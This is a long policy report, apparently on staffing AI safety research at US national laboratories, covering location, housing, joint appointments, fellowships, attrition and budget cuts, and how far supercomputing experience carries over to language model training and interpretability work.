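Berkeley Lab has the best location for a safety group. UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research are all in the same city, so a researcher could change jobs between any of them and the laboratory without moving house. SLAC is a few miles from Meta's headquarters. Sandia, a weapons laboratory based in New Mexico, also has a site in Livermore and can offer some jobs in California.

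Chicago has good universities and many machine learning jobs in finance and software, but the leading AI companies do little of their safety research there. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has offices in Seattle, near Microsoft and Amazon, but most of its staff work across the Cascade Mountains. No frontier AI company is within commuting distance of Los Alamos, Oak Ridge or Idaho Falls.

Housing costs nearly reverse this order. A laboratory researcher earning $150,000 would spend more than half of their gross pay on the mortgage for a typical Berkeley home, compared with about 20 percent for a typical home in Los Alamos. Someone earning $400,000 at Anthropic would also spend about 20 percent on the Berkeley home. Livermore's higher salaries reduce the difference but don't eliminate it, and many Bay Area staff rent or live farther inland.

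Cheap housing doesn't help much if a researcher's partner cannot find work. In the Bay Area, two people in technology can each choose among hundreds of employers. In Los Alamos, both may need jobs at the laboratory, and if one later wants to leave it, the family has to move.

### What contractors say about remote sites

In the audit of NNSA's workforce described earlier, GAO asked six contractors what made hiring difficult. Representatives of two said a remote location or high living costs made it harder to recruit and keep staff. Another mentioned local crime and the quality of the public schools. Representatives of every site cited location, pay or slow hiring among the reasons candidates turned down offers.

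Even so, between 80 and 93 percent of outside candidates accepted their offers from fiscal 2018 through 2022, and NNSA officials considered anything near 80 percent a good result. These rates don't show that location is a minor problem, because they leave out people who never applied, such as an interpretability researcher in San Francisco who rules out moving to New Mexico.

Los Alamos used to hire heavily from universities on the coasts, but Angela Mielke, one of its senior managers, told state legislators in July 2025 that the new staff were not always happy in northern New Mexico. The laboratory therefore now concentrates on recruiting from New Mexico and states with a similar landscape, such as Montana and Utah. Mielke said these recruits are less likely to be dismayed by the lack of shopping malls and late-night restaurants (Mencinger, 2025, *Los Alamos National Laboratory says it's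 planning another hiring blitz in FY2026*). Housing is also short. The laboratory had nearly 2,000 interns that summer, and some reportedly camped in the forest because they could not find rooms.

Recruiting from the region works well for Los Alamos National Laboratory's general workforce, 40 percent of whom are native New Mexicans, according to the laboratory. It would help much less in staffing a safety group, because most people who have led interpretability research work around San Francisco, London, Boston or New York, and few of them trained at universities in the mountain states.

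### Remote work

A researcher who studies open models can do almost all of the work from anywhere, since scientists already log in to Frontier and Aurora from other states. Remote work could solve the location problem for an unclassified group, if the laboratory allowed it.

Remote-work rules depend on the employer. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to bring their staff back to the office full time, with some exceptions. The order applies to civil servants, so the only national laboratory it directly affects is the National Energy Technology Laboratory. At each of the others, the operating contractor sets the policy.

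Before that order, nearly 4,000 of Sandia's about 14,000 employees had telework or remote-work agreements, according to a 2023 NNSA plan cited by GAO. Other contractors had also expanded remote work where they could, and one offered a schedule of four ten-hour days a week. But two of the six contractors said they could not offer as much remote work as their competitors, partly because classified work must be done on site. These figures are old, and remote work may be more restricted now.

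AI companies also require some office attendance. Anthropic's job advertisements have generally asked staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office, and OpenAI has expected three days a week. A laboratory that let a researcher live in San Francisco and visit Oak Ridge once a month would be more flexible than either company. However, a lead who was usually away would find it harder to train the group's junior members.

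### Paying for the commute

In the fiscal 2025 defense act, Congress gave NNSA another way to help with location by letting it reimburse contractors for carrying staff between a transit stop and their workplace, and for related costs such as parking lots and road improvements. NNSA still cannot pay for the trip from home to the stop. GAO's *NNSA Contractor Commuting* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only Los Alamos planned to use the authority. Contractors at the other seven NNSA sites said they had enough transport or parking, or had no transit nearby.

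More than 60 percent of the roughly 18,000 people who work at Los Alamos live outside the county, some of them in Santa Fe, 35 miles away, or Albuquerque. The roads carry more traffic at peak times than they can handle, and three employees died in crashes while commuting between 2021 and 2024. The contractor's plan would continue two free shuttle routes and add transit passes, more off-site parking, and vanpool subsidies of up to $325 a month. NNSA was still reviewing the plan in September 2025.

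The plan would cost about $74.4 million over six years, or roughly $690 per worker per year. In March 2025 the shuttles had 350 seats a day, enough for about 2 percent of the workforce. The contractor started them in 2023 to cope with the growing workforce that supports making plutonium parts for warheads. A free bus would make life easier for a researcher who already wants to live in Santa Fe, but it would not persuade many people to leave San Francisco.

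### The Michigan site

Los Alamos has also tried to take some of its work to where researchers already are. In December 2024, the laboratory and the University of Michigan announced plans for a computing center near Ann Arbor. The university's regents voted 7 to 1 on November 19, 2026, to approve $785 million in construction spending (Allnutt, 2026, *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project*).

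The site would have two buildings, according to the University of Michigan. A federal building of 240,000 square feet would house Los Alamos's work, including classified research. In a second building of about 50,000 square feet, professors, students and their partners would do unclassified research and publish the results. The university expects more than 200 permanent research jobs. A safety group would fit best in the smaller building, where a professor could work with Los Alamos scientists on open models.

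Several things could still stop or shrink the project. The university's $1.25 billion budget for the project includes $300 million from Los Alamos, but the university's president told a member of Congress that the laboratory had not committed any funds. A Los Alamos spokesperson said the classified center was not in NNSA's budget plans for future years (Giella, 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*). Local officials and many residents oppose the site because of noise, generator emissions and the risk to the Huron River. Michigan legislators have introduced a bill to end the university's power to override local zoning.

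Construction should begin in late 2027. The university expects to open the center in 2030, but Giella says 2031. A laboratory that wants a safety group this decade would have to house it elsewhere.

STPP (2026), the university's own science and technology policy program, objects for a different reason. It argues that money from national security agencies changes whole fields of research, because scientists adjust their questions to suit the sponsor. An interpretability group funded mainly by Los Alamos could face that pressure, for example if the laboratory wanted it to study models used for weapons simulation rather than public chatbots.

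The people who have moved so far are not AI researchers. Two Los Alamos physicists, Daniel Israel and Joshua Dolence, took joint appointments and moved to Michigan, according to *Sparking collaboration* (Gibson, 2025). The joint program now includes people who work on radiation detection, computational physics and power grid design.

### How a joint appointment works

In a joint appointment, one person holds posts at a university and a laboratory. One of the two, the home institution, usually remains the employer, paying the full salary and benefits and billing the other for an agreed share of the person's time. If a laboratory bought one day a week of the time of a professor who earns $220,000, it would cost the laboratory's sponsors about $95,000 a year at the benefits and overhead rates used earlier, compared with roughly $475,000 for the same person full time.

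Under the agreement between the two institutions, an invention normally belongs to the institution whose project paid for the work, and the government keeps a free license to use any invention it funded. Papers carry both affiliations, and those from the laboratory's projects go through the laboratory's review. Only the university can grant tenure, so a professor whose laboratory project loses its funding still has a job, which removes much of the risk described in the previous section.

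Joint posts are simplest at Berkeley, because the University of California employs both the professors and the laboratory's staff. Michael Mahoney, a statistician at the university, has also led a machine learning group at the laboratory. In 2021 Mahoney and colleagues showed that statistical patterns in a network's weights could predict, without any test data, how well it would perform compared with similar networks. This work is closer to interpretability than most laboratory research, because it draws conclusions about a model from its internals.

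The University of Chicago, which set up the company that runs Argonne, shares senior computer scientists with the laboratory. Rick Stevens and Ian Foster have been professors at the university while holding leading posts at Argonne. They built their reputations in supercomputing and in software that lets scientists share distant computers, then moved into AI.

Tennessee created its Governor's Chairs to bring well-known researchers to Oak Ridge. The state university gives them tenured posts and pays them jointly with the laboratory. Most of the chairs have gone to people in fields such as materials, energy and biology. The university and Oak Ridge also run a joint doctoral program in data science, in which students do their research with laboratory scientists.

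The arrangement has worked for decades, though mainly for supercomputing and the natural sciences. It could also work for safety research, because some professors with relevant expertise already work near a national laboratory and would not have to move. Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, Victor Veitch at Chicago and Christopher Potts at Stanford have published in recent years on the internal workings of language models.

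University researchers might want a laboratory's computers, since their own groups often have only a few dozen processors. In 2026 the Department of Energy asked outsiders what its laboratories could offer partners besides money, and 45 percent of the suggestions it categorized concerned access to data, instruments or computing, according to its *Genesis Mission Request for Information (RFI)* (2026).

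However, companies also want these professors and can offer them computers and equity. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its safety work. A professor who comes in one day a week can choose problems and judge results but cannot run a group, so the laboratory would also need at least one experienced full-time researcher. Otherwise, the professor's doctoral students would have to do most of the work.

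### Fellowships that feed the laboratories

The best-known fellowship is the Computational Science Graduate Fellowship, which DOE has funded since 1991. It has recently taken 30 to 40 new doctoral students a year, all US citizens or permanent residents. Fellows receive tuition and a stipend of about $45,000 for up to four years, and each spends 12 weeks at a DOE laboratory on a project outside their thesis.

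The 12 weeks work partly as a long job interview, and some fellows return. Anubhav Jain, a former fellow, leads a group at Berkeley that uses machine learning to search for new materials. But most alumni work at universities or companies, and perhaps a quarter have worked at a DOE laboratory. If one new fellow in ten studied interpretability and a quarter of those later joined a laboratory, all 17 laboratories together would gain fewer than one such researcher a year from the program.

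Postdoctoral fellowships are more promising, because several let the holder choose the subject. Livermore's Lawrence Fellowship pays for up to three years of largely self-directed research. Berkeley's Alvarez Fellowship is for computing and mathematics, and Argonne, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Sandia have similar awards. A young interpretability researcher could win one without first persuading a DOE program office that the subject is within its remit. But each laboratory offers only a few places a year, and a new fellow would probably find nobody on site who had done interpretability research.

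### What outsiders proposed in 2026

In January 2026 DOE asked universities, companies and other groups how to train people for the Genesis Mission, which it said would require 100,000 scientists and engineers over ten years. It received more than 270 responses. Respondents including Berkeley Lab, Howard University and Florida State University suggested more movement of staff between institutions, through arrangements such as joint appointments, rotating residencies, "bridge staff" who work for two institutions, and professors of practice, who qualify to teach through professional experience. The Computing Research Association wanted universities to create posts for laboratory and company experts to teach project-based courses.

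The University of Maine proposed that DOE pay for a student's education in return for a promise to work at a national laboratory or in another public job. That might keep a materials scientist in such a job, but it would work less well for an interpretability researcher. If DOE had spent $200,000 on the degree and the graduate could repay it to leave, the difference between a laboratory and a company salary would cover the debt in about a year and a half, even after tax. A company could also pay the debt as a signing bonus.

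Several respondents argued that the number of mentors limits how many people the country can train more than the number of courses or classroom seats does. This applies especially to safety research. If a laboratory has no experienced interpretability researcher, nobody there can supervise a student who wants to learn the subject, however many fellowships DOE pays for.

Most of the proposals are about "dual competency", or skill in both AI and another science. Some touch on safety; MIT's fusion center, for example, wanted students to learn AI safety for systems where a failure could cause harm. A group of federally funded AI institutes noted that using AI for science differs from studying AI itself, a point the Department of Energy lists among its "additional emergent themes".

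### The October 2026 fellowship

DOE's next step closely resembled one of the proposals, which was for fellowships that combine AI with another science and include time at a laboratory. In October 2026 it announced a pilot program in which about 100 doctoral students will each spend time at a company and at a national laboratory or one of its research facilities. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) puts the planned funding at up to $100 million, or about $1 million per student. Only $20 million of that is for fiscal 2027, and the rest depends on Congress.

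Under the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), the money goes to universities, which choose the students. The department expects to make five awards of $20 million each, and applications close on January 12, 2027. Students who start that autumn would finish in 2031. Each student must work on one of the Genesis Mission's science challenges. A student could learn some interpretability by examining how a model that designs fusion experiments reaches its answers, but a thesis on why chatbots deceive their users would be hard to fit into the rules.

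The company placement could help the laboratories by giving students experience with the newest models, which few laboratory staff have. But it would also introduce every student to an employer that can pay more, so the laboratories could lose some of them.

### Where new safety researchers train

People who want to enter AI safety usually train outside the national laboratories. MATS, a research program based mainly in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with mentors from companies, nonprofits and universities for about 12 weeks. That is nearly as long as the graduate fellowship's laboratory stay. Hundreds of people have completed MATS, and most have gone on to work in AI safety. Anthropic also runs a fellowship, with its researchers as mentors.

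DOE has no comparable program, but a laboratory could build on an existing one. Berkeley Lab could offer computing time and desks to MATS fellows who want to stay on after their 12 weeks, and hire the best of them as postdoctoral researchers. These hires would be junior, and the laboratory would still have to find the lead, but they would already have a research record in the subject and many would live a few miles away.

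## Do the laboratories lose their machine learning staff?

Some laboratories have lost well-known machine learning researchers to technology companies, but nobody publishes how many leave each year. At NNSA's sites, roughly 5 to 12 percent of all contractor staff left in a typical year between fiscal 2018 and 2023. The main AI companies probably lose 10 to 20 percent of their recent hires each year, so a laboratory safety group might keep its people about as well as a company team. But laboratory jobs became less secure in 2025 and 2026, mainly outside the weapons laboratories.

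### Departures from NNSA's sites

The most careful data come from GAO's 2024 audit of six contractors at seven NNSA sites, including the three weapons laboratories. Six of the sites set yearly staffing targets, and none fell below 93 percent of its target. The seventh sets hiring goals instead, and in fiscal 2022 it hired 15 percent more people than planned.

Attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, ranged from 5.3 percent to just over 12 percent, depending on the site and the year. These figures include people who lost their jobs and people who retired, with retirements making up between a quarter and more than half of the total. Attrition fell at most sites in 2020, when the pandemic made people wary of changing jobs, and rose over the next two years, when record numbers of Americans quit. NNSA officials told GAO that it then dropped from over 10 percent to around 8 percent in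 fiscal 2023 because of the extra midyear raises. But attrition also fell elsewhere in government and industry that year, so the raises probably explain only part of the drop.

NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) gives a lower rate for 2023, reporting that contractor turnover fell from 10.56 percent in fiscal 2022 to 6.71 percent in fiscal 2023, mostly because over a third fewer people left voluntarily. To calculate turnover, GAO's contractors generally divide departures by the number of staff at the start of the year, while NNSA divides by the average of the starting and final numbers, which gives a lower rate when a workforce is growing.

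Comparing the contractors' turnover rates with the much higher rates at private employers is misleading, because the private figures include seasonal and short-term workers, whom the contractors mostly leave out. Between 58 and 65 percent of workers in professional and business services left their jobs each year over the same period. When one contractor added its temporary employees, its rate more than doubled, to about 25 percent.

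Newer figures are scarce. In July 2026 GAO put the contractor workforce at about 59,000, slightly below the roughly 61,000 that NNSA's plan implies for September 2023. The two counts may not cover exactly the same people, but the rapid growth of earlier years has evidently stopped. GAO reported that by April 2025 NNSA had created a template for collecting the same workforce data from every contractor. At the time of the audit, NNSA did not collect contractors' exit surveys, so it could not have known how many people had left for AI companies.

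### Why the totals don't settle the question

Machine learning researchers are too few to affect these totals much. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 employees, of whom 200 work on machine learning. If 20 percent of the machine learning staff and 7 percent of everyone else leave in a year, the laboratory's overall rate is only 7.3 percent. The totals also include welders, guards and technicians, whom companies such as OpenAI rarely recruit.

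The high acceptance rates described earlier have the same weakness, because they cover every kind of job. NNSA officials review acceptance rates for hard-to-fill jobs, but GAO published only the overall range. NNSA lists cybersecurity, science and engineering among the fields where its sites find it hardest to hire and keep people.

The National Academies were more pessimistic about computing staff in particular. Their 2023 study found that the weapons laboratories had significant difficulty recruiting and retaining them. It attributed this to competition from industry, the small number of US citizens in graduate science programs, and the tendency of new computer scientists to choose fields other than scientific computing. According to a 2020 DOE report quoted in the study, large internet companies regularly paid strong new computer science graduates over $300,000 a year in salary, bonus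 and stock. The committee gave no departure rate for computing staff, so the study doesn't show whether they leave more often than other employees.

The directors of the three weapons laboratories were more positive at a conference in early 2024. *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that all three had reduced attrition. Thom Mason of Los Alamos expected to need about 800 new people a year, about 7 percent of the laboratory's staff, to replace those who left. Kim Budil of Livermore said the technology industry's downturn had reduced competition for workers in the Bay Area. This reduced competition is unlikely to have lasted for machine learning staff, given what AI companies were offering by 2025.

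James Peery, then director of Sandia, said pay was getting "closer and closer to market conditions", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Post COVID, recruiting okay, retention still challenging at nuke labs, directors say* (2024). But he also said that people were disproportionately leaving after three to seven years. Losing someone at that stage would hurt a safety group, because a new graduate who joined to learn interpretability would by then have a publication record and could probably run projects alone. AI companies would also be most interested in hiring them at that point.

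In NNSA's data, staff with less than five years at their site had a lower turnover rate than other groups, about 6 percent in fiscal 2023, though they made up over half of all departures because there were so many of them. This lower rate can be reconciled with the account above, because retirements raise the rate among older staff and an average for the first five years can hide a rise in the fourth and fifth.

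### Where some laboratory researchers went

Public career histories provide partial evidence. In 2018 a team from Berkeley, Oak Ridge and the chip company Nvidia won a share of the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in supercomputing, for using deep learning to find storms in climate simulations. Six of the paper's twelve authors worked for Nvidia and six for the laboratories. The table lists five of the laboratory authors and six other researchers known for machine learning work at a laboratory, with their positions around 2025 in the last column.

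| Researcher | Laboratory | On the 2018 prize team | Later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorsten Kurth | Berkeley | Yes | Nvidia |
| Prabhat | Berkeley | Yes | Microsoft |
| Ankur Mahesh | Berkeley | Yes | A climate start-up, then a doctorate at UC Berkeley with research at the laboratory |
| Jack Deslippe | Berkeley | Yes | Stayed |
| Michael Matheson | Oak Ridge | Yes | Stayed |
| Karthik Kashinath | Berkeley | No | Nvidia |
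| Jaideep Pathak | Berkeley | No | Nvidia |
| Sam Ade Jacobs | Livermore | No | Microsoft |
| Bhavya Kailkhura | Livermore | No | Stayed |
| Arvind Ramanathan | Oak Ridge | No | Argonne |
| Prasanna Balaprakash | Argonne | No | Oak Ridge |

Five of the eleven left for large technology companies, including Prabhat, who had led the Berkeley group that worked on machine learning for science. The list shows that a laboratory can lose several members of a strong team within a few years. It can't be used to estimate an attrition rate, because it is short and favors Berkeley's climate researchers, and because people who join famous companies are easier to trace.

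None of the five went to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and cloud computing that scientists use, so they had an obvious use for people who could run neural networks on very large machines. The two companies also let their new hires continue similar research. Kurth, Kashinath and Pathak later built a weather model, FourCastNet, with researchers still at Berkeley. The laboratory lost employees but kept them as collaborators, which might also happen if a safety researcher left for a company that publishes interpretability work.

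Ramanathan and Balaprakash moved between national laboratories. A similar move between two NNSA sites would count as a departure and a hire in NNSA's statistics, so some of the reported turnover is not a loss to the laboratories as a whole.

### Layoffs and budget cuts in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Energy (2025) asked Congress to raise NNSA's budget by 24.5 percent and cut science funding by about 14 percent for fiscal 2026. Congress rejected the science cut in January 2026 and gave the Office of Science about $8.4 billion, slightly more than the year before. By then, several laboratories had begun to shrink.

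| Laboratory | Date | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | May 2025 | At least 114 jobs |
| Berkeley | July 2025 | Layoffs planned, number not yet known |
| Jefferson | August 2025 | About 65 voluntary departures sought |
| Sandia | June to October 2025 | About 400 jobs |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | February 2026 | 134 jobs |

Berkeley's director, Michael Witherell, told staff in an internal video that the expected federal budget made reductions "unavoidable" (Marshall, 2025, *‘Unavoidable’ layoffs coming to DOE lab*). Managers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies blamed the 2026 cuts on funding constraints, an uncertain budget and DOE's priorities, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *National Laboratory of the Rockies Cuts 134 Jobs in Latest DOE-Driven Retrenchment*. Argonne and Fermilab also offered the buyouts mentioned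 earlier.

Sandia cut staff despite growth in weapons spending. The laboratory had added jobs every year since 2011, according to KANW's *Sandia Labs director* (2025), but in June 2025 it announced cuts of between 170 and 510 positions, the Albuquerque Journal reported. 300 employees took voluntary severance packages and the laboratory let 100 temporary staff go without severance, according to the New Mexico reporter Lauren Lifke. Sandia cited budget pressures, rising costs and changing program needs. Its spending still reached a record $5.2 billion that year, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia director says ‘our impact today is real’*, but the increase of $41 million, or 0.8 percent, was less than inflation.

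Los Alamos was in a better position. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Mason covers pits, traffic, environment and more during year-end Public Town Hall* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Mason expected a stable budget and continued hiring in some areas. For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $27.44 billion for nuclear weapons work, 35 percent more than Congress provided through the regular 2026 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

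President Trump's freeze on federal civilian hiring, which lasted from January to October 2025, directly affected only the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The government shutdown that autumn, which ended on November 12, worried more people. Three weeks into it, NNSA had sent 1,400 federal employees home without pay and could pay its contractors only until the end of October, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025).

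The laboratories have not said how many machine learning staff lost their jobs, but managers had reasons to protect them. Jefferson, for example, wanted to cut its workforce by 7 percent while putting more emphasis on data science and AI, according to *Jefferson Lab seeks voluntary 7% workforce reduction* (Janney, 2025). Voluntary buyouts are still risky for a laboratory, because the people who can most easily find other work have the best reason to accept. A machine learning engineer could take the severance and start at a company for twice the salary.

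### Turnover at AI companies

AI companies also lose many people. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public job profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's new employees were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. The table converts these figures into yearly rates, assuming that the same share leaves each year.

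| Employer | Staff counted | Share leaving per year |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA contractors, fiscal 2022 | All | 10.6% |
| NNSA contractors, fiscal 2023 | All | 6.7% |
| Anthropic | Recent hires | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | Recent hires | 12% |
| OpenAI | Recent hires | 18% |
| Meta | Recent hires | 20% |

The comparison is rough because the NNSA figures include retirements, which are rare at a young company, and cover many jobs that AI companies don't have. But it gives no reason to think that the laboratories are unusually bad at keeping staff.

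Safety researchers in particular move often. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, then left Anthropic about six months later for a start-up. Chris Olah, who did much to establish interpretability as a field, worked at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the number of people working there on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months.

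Companies can respond quickly when they fear losing people. In December 2025 OpenAI dropped a rule that new employees had to stay six months before they began to earn their equity. Companies also cut jobs when priorities change, as Meta did in October 2025 with about 600 positions in its AI division.

A small group is vulnerable even when annual departure rates are fairly low. If each of two research leads has a 7 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both are still there after three years is about 65 percent (0.93⁶). At OpenAI's 18 percent departure rate, it is about 30 percent. A laboratory safety lead's annual chance of leaving would probably be between 7 and 18 percent, because AI companies would keep making offers that a typical laboratory employee never gets. A company can often replace a lead by promoting someone or hiring from a competitor, but a laboratory with only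 two leads may have nobody else who can supervise the work.

### Moves from companies to laboratories

Some researchers move from companies to laboratories. Bogdan Nicolae worked at IBM and Huawei before joining Argonne, where he studies how to store and recover the data that large computing jobs produce, including AI training runs. Mahesh returned to Berkeley after working at a start-up. But no prominent interpretability or alignment researcher is known to have left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind for a permanent job at one of the 17 laboratories. One possible reason is that the laboratories lack safety groups for them to join.

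Entrepreneurial leave lets laboratory employees try the private sector for a limited time and then return, which could encourage movement in both directions. Brouns (2024), in *Strengthening the National Labs’ Workforce*, interviewed current and former staff of seven laboratories and found strong support for it. Congress authorized such programs in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, but the laboratories apply them unevenly. Brouns also found that weaker pensions had removed one reason to stay for a whole career.

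A year at an AI company would give a safety researcher experience with unreleased models that no laboratory can offer. The laboratory would benefit only if the researcher came back, and many might not after a year on a company salary.

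## Does supercomputing experience carry over to modern machine learning?

Supercomputing experience carries over well to running large models, but poorly to deciding which experiments are worth doing. By the end of 2023, engineers at Oak Ridge had run a language model with a trillion weights on 3,072 processors, though only to measure its speed. Of the five jobs in a safety group, a laboratory could probably fill the computing-cluster engineer role from its own staff, and the research engineer role after some retraining, but it would have to hire a research lead from outside.

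### Simulations and language models

A climate simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each processor a share of them. After every step, neighboring processors exchange messages about the air that crosses their boundaries. Programmers usually store each number in 64 bits, or about 16 digits, because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps.

Like a large supercomputer simulation, training a language model takes thousands of processors that constantly exchange messages. But neural networks tolerate rounding, so engineers speed up training by doing most of the arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Each of Aurora's graphics processors can perform 45 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and 458 trillion on 16-bit ones, according to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Argonne weather model.

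| Task | Physics simulation | Large-model work | Does the skill carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | Each processor gets a region of space | Each processor gets part of the model or of the text | Mostly |
| Surviving hardware failures | Save the state regularly and restart | The same, plus checks for corrupted weights | Mostly |
| Choosing numerical precision | Usually 64 bits | Mostly 16 bits or fewer | Partly |
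| Preparing data | Measurements and starting conditions | Trillions of words to filter and mix | Partly |
| Post-training | No equivalent | Example answers, ratings and reinforcement learning | Little |
| Planning runs | A few long runs, scheduled in advance | Many short runs, each depending on the last | Little |

The work of training a large model has to be divided because the model doesn't fit on one processor. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common training method takes at least 16 bytes of memory per weight. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs at least 112 gigabytes, and each half of an Aurora processor has 64. HPC engineers have worked on similar problems for decades.

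Supercomputing staff also know about hardware failures. A broken node (one of the computers that make up a supercomputer) normally stops the whole job, but sometimes it keeps running and produces invalid numbers, which can spread to every weight in the model. The software that Vooturi and colleagues wrote for Aurora checks each processor for invalid numbers and, if it finds any, stops the run and swaps in a spare node. It also keeps two saved copies of the run, in case the machine fails while overwriting one of them.

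Data preparation is partly a supercomputing problem. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes two tools built by Argonne staff, one that picks a suitable PDF reader for each scientific paper and another that removes duplicate documents much faster than the standard method. Even with fast tools, engineers still have to work out how much computer code or chemistry to put in the training text, which they usually do by training small models on different mixtures.

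Post-training, the stage in which OpenAI taught InstructGPT to follow instructions, is even less familiar. It often uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. The software changes quickly. In an August 2026 course, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) recommended a July 2025 survey of reinforcement learning tools but warned that the tools had improved since.

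### What an interpretability experiment needs

Suppose a group wants to know whether Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, has an internal pattern that is specific to lying. A typical experiment would have five steps:

1. A research scientist writes several hundred pairs of prompts that are alike except that one prompt in each pair gives the model a reason to lie.
2. A research engineer runs the model on these prompts and on a large amount of ordinary text, and records the activity of one layer.
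3. The engineer trains a sparse autoencoder on the recordings to break the activity into separate patterns.
4. The scientist looks for patterns that are active during lies but not honest answers, and reads examples to rule out duller explanations, such as a pattern for fiction.
5. The scientist suppresses the best candidate and checks whether the model lies less often than it does when a random pattern is suppressed.

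An HPC engineer would be useful in the second and third steps. The model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it has to run on several processors. Recording one layer for a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would produce about 16 terabytes of data, enough to cause trouble on a shared file system.

The other three steps depend on judgment about language models. Many candidate patterns turn out to respond to something else, and then the scientist has to write better prompts and start again. A group might repeat this cycle dozens of times, so it needs quick access to a few processors. Interpretability research does not usually involve training a large model from scratch, but alignment experiments often require post-training, for example to create a deceptive model to test detection methods on.

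### The trillion-weight model on Frontier

Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, measured how efficiently Oak Ridge's supercomputer could train models of three sizes. The largest needed at least 14 terabytes of memory, and each processor had 64 gigabytes. (The study counts each half of Frontier's double chips as a processor.)

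The team split every layer across the eight processors of a single node, where the connections are fastest, and divided the model's 128 layers into 64 groups. One copy of the model therefore used 512 processors. Six copies, each processing different text, used 3,072.

Training ran at 38 percent of the processors' theoretical top speed for a model with 22 billion weights, 36 percent for one with 175 billion and 32 percent for one with a trillion. These were respectable results on chips that few people had used for language models. Google reported 46 percent for its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

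Most of the software was written for Nvidia chips, but Frontier uses AMD chips. The Oak Ridge team translated Nvidia-specific code with an automatic tool, compiled some components in advance because AMD's system could not compile them during a run, and worked with AMD's developers to get AMD versions of missing libraries. A research engineer in a safety group at Oak Ridge would need the same skills whenever a new interpretability tool was written for Nvidia hardware.

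However, the team trained the trillion-weight model for only ten steps. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, by the paper's estimate. At the measured speed of 61.2 trillion operations a second per processor, the time on 3,072 processors would be:

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3,072 × 61.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.4 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 20 years.

All of Frontier's roughly 75,000 processors would need ten months, if they stayed equally efficient and nobody else used the machine. Dash and colleagues said they were studying speed and did not aim to produce an accurate model. Their results are good evidence of engineering skill, but little evidence of whether the team could have trained a useful model.

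AMD's software has improved since 2023. AMD's *Zyphra* (2026) reports that the company Zyphra trained a model with 74 billion weights entirely on AMD chips and built a reinforcement learning system for it. Recovery from failures was still a weakness in February 2026, when *Posts by Haishuo Kong* described the usual restart methods on large AMD systems as often brittle.

### AuroraGPT

Argonne went further than Oak Ridge's speed test by training language models on trillions of tokens. Its AuroraGPT project, which began with LDRD money, aims to build models that help scientists. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes a plan for models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more weights.

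The models Argonne has described so far are much smaller. *AuroraGPT*, a December 2025 talk (Foreman, 2025), describes one with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens and one with 2 billion weights trained on 7 trillion. Training each took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Meta used almost nine times as many to train its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, released in April 2024.

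The 7-billion-weight run used 64 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes, so the size of the machine was not the limit. Foreman blamed new hardware, missing software support, an unstable network and a file system that other users' jobs could disrupt. PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, had gaps on Aurora's Intel chips. According to Foreman's website, sam.onl (2026), the team therefore began with its own adapted version of another program, but by early 2026 had found that version more trouble to maintain than it was worth.

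Some of the problems suited HPC engineers well. Preparing an index of 2 trillion tokens took about an hour because the original program ran on a single device. The team rewrote it to run in parallel, which cut the time to two minutes.

The habit of using as many processors as possible caused another problem. When engineers add copies of a model to speed up training, each step usually covers more text. Beyond a certain amount, the extra text improves the model very little and can make training unstable. In 2023 Dash and colleagues knew of no open model trained with more than 16 million tokens per step, and they expected the amount of text per step to be a major challenge on Frontier. AuroraGPT's 2-billion-weight model used about 50 million tokens per step. The Argonne team compared five methods of updating the weights, and only one kept training stable with a low error. So a run can keep a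 supercomputer busy and still train a model inefficiently, a trade-off that engineers don't learn from simulation work.

The models' quality is hard to judge because Argonne's model card for a version tuned to follow instructions gives no benchmark scores. Vooturi and colleagues at Intel provide a better comparison for the machine itself. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on Aurora, closely following a recipe the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI had published for its OLMoE model. Their model averaged 67.0 percent on nine benchmarks, while OLMoE, which was trained on about 30 percent more text, averaged 68.5 percent.

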